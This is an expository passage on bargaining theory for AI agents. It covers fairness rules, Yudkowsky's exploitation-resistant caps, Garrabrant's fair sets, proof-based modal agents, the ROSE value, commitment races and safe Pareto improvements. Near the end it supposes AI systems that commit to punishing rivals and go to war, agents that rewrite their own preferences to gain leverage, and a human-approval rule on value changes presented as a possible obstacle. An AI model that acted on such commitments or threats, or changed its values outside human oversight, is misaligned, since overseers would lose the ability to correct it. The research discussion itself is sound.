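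How we divide the hypotheses can also affect the result. If we split "I am Bo" into "I am Bo and it is raining" and "I am Bo and it is dry", Bo's utility enters the product twice and Ann's share falls to 50 coins. Demski mentions that we could instead weight each hypothesis by its probability, as Garrabrant does with people. If the two new hypotheses are equally likely, this restores Ann's 66.7 coins. Treutlein notes that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived the same kind of weights in 1972, partly from an axiom that splitting a type of player in two should make no difference.

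A more serious failure occurs when two hypotheses are directly opposed, so that anything good for one is equally bad for the other. Neither can gain without the other losing, so both gains are always zero. Even if a third hypothesis could gain 10 without either of them losing, the product would be 0 × 0 × 10, the same as under the fallback, and the agent would have no reason to take the improvement. If the agent considers so many utility functions that each has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvement exists. Demski suggests that the agent might then have to seek improvements only for a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the correct one.

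## When agents hold different ideas of fairness

Demski could pick Nash's rule out of habit because he was designing a single agent. If two designers each pick a rule, their agents may disagree. Suppose Ann's program uses Nash's rule and Bo's uses equal money. In the game of secret claims, Ann claims 66.7 coins and Bo claims 50, so both get nothing. Both programs are impartial about names, and either would have done well if both agents had run it.

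### Learned norms that clash

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found the same failure in agents that learn by trial and error. One of their games is a lopsided relative of the Battle of the Sexes, which the players repeat many times:

| | Second player picks Bach | Second player picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
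| First player picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each of three policies has a reasonable principle behind it. Always picking Bach together maximizes the players' total payoff, while always picking Stravinsky together maximizes the payoff of the worse-off player. Tossing a shared coin to choose between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, agents trained on the same principle did slightly worse with strangers than with their training partners, and agents trained on different principles did much worse. In a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins, some agents mistook the other player's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished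 it.

The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. If the other agent seemed to be following a different principle from that list, the agent picked again at random from it, and it punished only behaviour that fitted no principle on the list. Pairs now failed only when their lists had nothing in common. But an agent with a long list is easy to exploit. In the game above, a first player who accepts either concert gets 2 against an opponent who accepts only Stravinsky, but would get 4 against one who accepts only the other concert.

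These were small networks in two-player games, and learning methods have changed a great deal since 2021. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the method, because any agent that adapts to the other side's idea of fairness gives the other side a reason to adopt one that favors itself.

### A cap on the other side's share

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to compromise without creating that incentive. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times by agents that can read each other's code. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player therefore gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

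Now suppose the other agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. This is better for you than 8, but if you accept, every agent that reads your code will offer you the same deal instead of the equal one. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse.

But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent. You both get less than 12, so the other agent has gained nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other agent also gets less than it would at the outcome you consider fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a fair outcome in mind and doesn't say how to find it.

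In the simplest version, each agent caps the other's share at the amount it considers fair, and accepts any outcome within that cap. Ann thinks 33.3 coins is fair for Bo, and Bo thinks 50 is fair for Ann. The best outcome that both accept gives Ann 50 coins and Bo 33.3, and nobody gets the remaining 16.7. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong described this outcome as each player getting what the other considers fair for them.

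| Rule Ann considers fair | Rule Bo considers fair | Ann's coins | Bo's coins | Coins wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Nash | Equal money | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Relative utilitarian | Equal money | 50 | 25 | 25 |

When each agent favours itself, the amount wasted equals the gap between their two ideas of fairness. A small disagreement therefore wastes little, whereas in the game of secret claims the agents lose everything if there is any such gap.

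### Why the cap should slope

With a flat cap, Ann's share depends only on Bo's idea of fairness, so she neither gains nor loses by exaggerating her own. This bothered one commenter because a flat cap gives no protection against "pirates", hypothetical agents that pick whichever outcome is worst for the other side when they are indifferent themselves.

Yudkowsky's own version penalizes exaggeration. Each step away from what you consider fair must leave the other agent with less, even if you lose more than it does. He gives the sequence (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with your own payoff first, and recommends stopping and falling back to the Nash equilibrium if the terms become too skewed.

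The slope matters most when a few agents are pushovers. Suppose everyone values coins linearly and most agents consider 50 each fair. With flat caps, an agent that starts asking for 80 still gets 50 from most of the others. If it meets a pushover who will accept 20, it gets 80 instead. So every agent has a reason to ask for 80, and when two agents who do so meet, they cap each other at 20 and waste 60 coins.

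Suppose the agents who favour equal shares lower their cap by a tenth of a coin for every coin they fall short of 50. An agent that asks for 80 leaves them with 20, so they allow it only 47. Compared with asking for 50, it loses 3 coins against these agents and gains 30 against a pushover, so asking for 80 pays only if more than one agent in 11 is a pushover. Lowering the cap faster would deter such demands even if pushovers were more common, but it would also waste more coins when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair.

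Some limits remain. If Ann sees that 16.7 coins are being wasted, she may offer to soften her view of fairness if Bo softens his, and Armstrong pointed out that this negotiation leaves room for blackmail. The penalty also works only if the other agent can't make up the loss elsewhere. Yudkowsky notes that selling someone half as many paperclips, on terms you consider unfair to you, doesn't penalise them if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

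### Refusing some of the time

Often an agent can't choose an intermediate outcome, because the other side makes one offer and won't discuss it. Under the same rule, the agent then accepts the offer with a certain probability.

Suppose Ann offers Bo the Nash split, 66.7 coins for her and 33.3 for him, and he considers 50 each fair.

1. If Bo always accepts, Ann gets 66.7, so she has no reason to offer 50.
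2. If he accepts with probability *p*, she gets 66.7*p* on average.
3. This is less than 50 whenever *p* is below 75%.
4. So Bo accepts with a probability of, say, 74%. Ann gets 49.3 coins on average, slightly less than the 50 she would get by offering what he considers fair.

Bo's average utility is about 4.3, compared with nothing if he always refused. In general, if the other agent would gain *Y* from the fair outcome and a larger amount *Y*′ from its own offer, both measured against no deal, an agent should accept the offer with probability just under *Y*/*Y*′.

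Responding like this requires knowing the other agent's utility function. If Bo makes the offer instead and proposes 50 each, Ann compares his utility from 33.3 coins (5.77) with his utility from 50 (7.07), and accepts just under 82% of the time. If she wrongly believed that he valued coins linearly, she would accept only two thirds of the time and waste more than necessary. Agents might also lie about their preferences to get better treatment. Readable source code makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, since an agent could have rewritten its own preferences before the talks began.

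The rule also improves on the earlier choice between always yielding and always refusing when a program demands $9 out of $10. Always refusing was better than always yielding only if more than a fifth of opponents would adjust their demands to the agent's policy. Under the rule, an agent that considers $5 fair can accept the remaining $1 with probability 55%. A program that demands $9 then averages $4.95, so responsive opponents ask for $5 instead, and the agent still averages 55 cents against the others. This beats always yielding if more than about a tenth of opponents are responsive.

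### Non-exploited bargaining

Garrabrant later generalized the rule to any number of players and any finite list of actions. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be willing to exploit others. The players then choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those in everyone's set.

This would be useless if the sets had nothing in common, so he restricts them. For anything the others might do, a player must have at least one response that leaves it unexploited. The acceptable responses must also form a convex set, so that a mixture of two of them is acceptable, and they must not jump suddenly as the others' behaviour changes. The sets then always overlap:

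1. Take any combination of strategies, including randomised ones. For each player, find the responses that would leave that player unexploited.
2. Together, these give a rule that turns each combination of strategies into a set of combinations.
3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also a standard way to prove that Nash equilibria exist, applies to rules like this. Some combination must belong to the set that the rule assigns to it.
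4. In that combination, every player is already making an acceptable response, so it lies in everyone's fair set.

The common outcomes also form a closed set, so at least one of them can't be improved for one player without making another worse off or leaving some player's fair set.

Garrabrant's second example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. Their utilities are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. If both always cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither ever cooperates, each gets 0.

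Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. It would then get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the other would get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. It lowers this allowance by 0.1 for every unit it falls short of 1.1. The first player therefore accepts an outcome with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ only if

*u*₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*₁)

and the second player's condition is the same with the players swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions gives the players the same utility *u*, with *u* = 0.69 + 0.1*u*. So *u* is 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77. Both cooperate about 77% of the time. They lose less than a quarter of the gain from full cooperation, even though each thinks the other owes it more.

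We can see what the slope does by making one player more moderate, so that it claims 1, allows the other 1, and uses the same slope.

| Claims | First player's utility | Second player's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First claims 1, second claims 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Both claim 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each player does slightly better by claiming 1 than by claiming 1.1, whatever the other claims. But if the other player still claims 1.1, the one who claims 1 gains little, and most of the benefit goes to the other player.

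Fair sets don't always determine a single division. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the first player considers itself exploited only if it gets less than the second, and the second player always cooperates and considers that fair. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is then acceptable to both. These outcomes range from 1 for each player to 2 for the first and −1 for the second. All of them are Pareto optimal, and the method doesn't determine which one the players reach. It works better with agents that ask for too much than with agents that ask for too little.

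### Agreement by proof

Patrick LaVictoire, one of the researchers behind FairBot, worked out how programs could apply flat caps by searching for proofs. Suppose two programs can reach payoffs of (3, 2), (2, 3), and any mixture of these with the no-deal outcome (0, 0). The first program treats (3, 2) as fair and the second treats (2, 3) as fair. Each caps the other's payoff at 2, so they should end up at (2, 2).

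LaVictoire's modal bargaining agents, named after the modal logic that describes such proofs, would get there as follows:

1. Both programs have the same list of possible outcomes: (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2), and finally no deal.
2. They go through the list together. At each outcome it accepts, a program looks for a proof that the other will play its part. It skips the outcomes it doesn't accept.
3. The first program tries (3, 2), but the second skips it, so the search fails. The same happens with (2, 3), with the programs' roles reversed.
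4. Both try (2, 2). As with two FairBots, a Löbian proof exists that both will play their parts, so they do.

The programs must agree on the order because of a technical limit on proofs. To reach (2, 2), each program has to fail at an earlier outcome, and the other has to prove that it failed. A proof system can't do this for its own searches because it can't prove its own consistency, so the programs use a stronger system for each new outcome on the list. If they listed the same outcome in different places, their searches might not match, and they could fail to reach a deal.

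The list is an arbiter, because it is a convention that comes from outside the agents' own maximising. It is harmless when each program favours itself, because the two programs then have only one best outcome in common, and any order that puts better outcomes before worse ones gives the same result. But if the caps are generous enough to leave several good outcomes, the one listed first is chosen, and each program would prefer a list that favours it.

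One suggested fix was for each program to accept only outcomes that give both players no more than they would get at its own fair point. This leaves a single best outcome, but it can be wasteful. If two people each think the other should have a dollar, neither may take it, and they have to burn it. Another suggestion needs no shared list. Each program draws outcomes at random from those it accepts, strongly favouring those it ranks highly, and tests one at each step. The first outcome that both test at the same step will probably be close to the intended one. The programs still have to agree to use this procedure, but neither needs information about the other's idea of fairness in advance.

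### Threats and the ROSE value

The methods so far assume that both agents know what will happen if they fail to agree. In Nash's theory of threats, an agent can change that outcome by making a threat. The bargainer whose weapon would cost her 10 coins and her opponent 30 got 60 of the 100 coins without using it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests a different fallback, in which each agent does the best it can for itself if talks fail, without trying to hurt the other.

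A proposal from 2022, the ROSE value, goes further. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction", and the definition starts with games in which the players can pay each other:

1. Imagine that the first player acts first and the second replies selfishly.
2. The first player can pay the second to choose the reply with the largest total instead. She has to pay just enough to match what he would get from his selfish reply, and keeps the rest. She chooses the action that leaves her the most, which we can call her surplus.
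3. Calculate the second player's surplus in the same way, with him acting first.
4. Each player gets half of the largest possible total, plus half of the amount by which its own surplus exceeds the other's. (If its surplus is smaller, it gets that much less.)

Suppose two people get 50 coins each if both join a project and nothing otherwise. If the first joins, the total is 100 coins. The second would get 50 of those by replying selfishly, so the first person's surplus is the remaining 50. The second person's surplus is also 50, and each gets 50.

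If she now has the weapon and uses it when she acts first, his selfish payoff falls from 50 to 20, so she can pay him less. But the total falls from 100 to 60, which reduces her surplus to 40. She does better not to use the weapon, and each still gets 50 coins. Even if using it cost her nothing, the total would fall by as much as his payoff, so she would gain nothing by threatening him.

The ROSE value resembles Yudkowsky's rule. Each player treats the result of acting first as fair and caps the other's payoff accordingly. The caps determine a fallback, and the players split equally any gains over it.

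In bargaining without transferable utility, it gives Ann and Bo yet another split, with 55.6 coins for Ann and 44.4 for Bo. At that split, one unit of Bo's utility trades for 13.3 of Ann's. Ann is 44.4 units short of her best outcome, and Bo is 3.33 units short of his, which is also worth 44.4 of Ann's units at this rate. Some problems have several points where the two shortfalls match in this way, so the agents might still have to bargain over which to use.

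The case for the ROSE value is strongest in two-player games where one player's only possible action is to pay the other. In those games, it is the only outcome that satisfies five fairly mild conditions, one of which is that an opponent's ability to destroy your utility shouldn't change what you get. No equally satisfying proof exists for general games. The ROSE value also resists only some threats, and its inventor describes conditional threats that still work.

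A reader raised a different difficulty, which is that the same two people would reach very different prices depending on when they made the deal. In the reader's example, a baker has spent $1 on ingredients and can now give his bread to Alice or bin it. Under the ROSE value, she pays him one cent, and no baker could survive on that. If he had phoned before baking, she would have agreed to $1.01.

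### The race to commit first

If timing matters, agents will want to act early. Suppose an agent can prove what its source code is. It rewrites itself to demand 80 of 100 coins, whatever happens, and sends the other agent the proof. If the other agent only looks at its remaining options, it will accept 20. But if both agents rewrite themselves this way at the same moment, both demand 80 and get nothing.

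Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a general danger for agents that judge actions entirely by their consequences. Such agents are bullies, because they make threats whenever threats will work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats regardless of how the threats arose. Whoever commits first can therefore control the others. "First" here means before learning what the other agent will do, not necessarily earlier in time, so two agents that never meet and only reason about each other can race too.

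Pressure to commit early also pushes agents to commit before thinking carefully. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. In the 100-coin example, these two rules differ by fewer than 5 coins, and with flat caps, Ann and Bo would have lost only that difference. The harm depended much less on the size of the disagreement than on how the agents had committed to respond to it.

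Agents have less reason to race to commit first if they expect that unfair commitments will never be rewarded. For example, an agent that considers 50 coins fair can accept a demand for 80 with a probability of 62%, which gives the other agent 49.6 coins on average, slightly less than a fair demand would. This policy doesn't deter an agent that committed without foreseeing it, or one that hopes to commit before the policy is in place. Some agents may even avoid working out what others will do, in case the answer weakens their position.

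One proposal that might help is a mandatory delay, in which commitments aren't binding until a fixed period has passed and each agent has confirmed or withdrawn its own, taking the others' decisions into account. The delay could start new races over the final decision, though. In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could escape commitment races by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is only that agents whose commitments overlap slightly can keep the conflict from escalating.

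Agents can also fight because they can't see each other's claims clearly. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a game in which one player claims some resources and another sees the claim imperfectly, then accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences perfectly, and it is more likely when the observation is noisier. If they play repeatedly, the second player can deter aggressive claims as long as both know what the second player saw, but deterrence may be impossible if only the second player knows.

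### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may still agree to make their fights less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021. In their framework, people send representatives to play a game without knowing how the representatives will play. Under mild assumptions about the representatives, the people can sometimes have them play a different game whose result is certain to be at least as good for everyone.

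The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026. One of its two main examples is the renegotiation program. Suppose Ann and Bo value coins linearly, both demand 60, and a clash leads to a fight that costs each of them 30 coins. Each could replace its program with one that works like this:

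- If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, behave exactly as before.
- If it is, make the same demand as before. If the demands clash, propose a better outcome than the fight, and take it if the other program proposes the same one.

If both agents propose walking away with nothing, each avoids losing 30 without lowering its demand or accepting the other's idea of fairness.

The other example is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten something whose loss would be harmless. Suppose a robot guarding a warehouse decides to treat the burning of a certain empty crate as equal to losing the warehouse. An extortionist can now get just as much by threatening the crate, and a crate is easier to burn. If the robot refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, only the crate burns.

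These methods create a moral hazard, because an agent may demand more when it loses less in a fight. Suppose seven in ten opponents would settle for 20 coins and the others insist on 50. An agent that demands 50 always gets it. If it demands 80, it gets 80 from the first group and a fight with the second. If it loses 30 coins in each fight, it averages 47, which is worse than demanding 50. If it loses nothing, the average rises to 56 and demanding 80 is better. The second group would then face more fights and might refuse to take part.

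The Center therefore looks for conditions that would reassure the other side. One is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part. A stricter one may be that they must not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. It is an open question which of these the other side would require.

The agents must also choose the same improvement. Instead of fighting, Ann and Bo could walk away, take 40 coins each, take 50 each, or let one of them have 60. Both prefer any of these to fighting, but they disagree about which is best, so they face the selection problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that under certain assumptions about what agents believe and can verify, each will prefer to use the same improvement, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand. If Ann and Bo each demand 60, this guarantees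 each of them at least 40 coins, the same amount that flat caps would give them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by accident. For example, developers might adopt a sensible-sounding rule that a system can't change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no humans to ask. The Center's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) also counts such design choices as commitments, including norms of impartiality that developers write into a specification others can audit.

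The agenda includes plans to test when current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Its evidence so far is informal. The Center's researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though the models help with some of the conceptual work.
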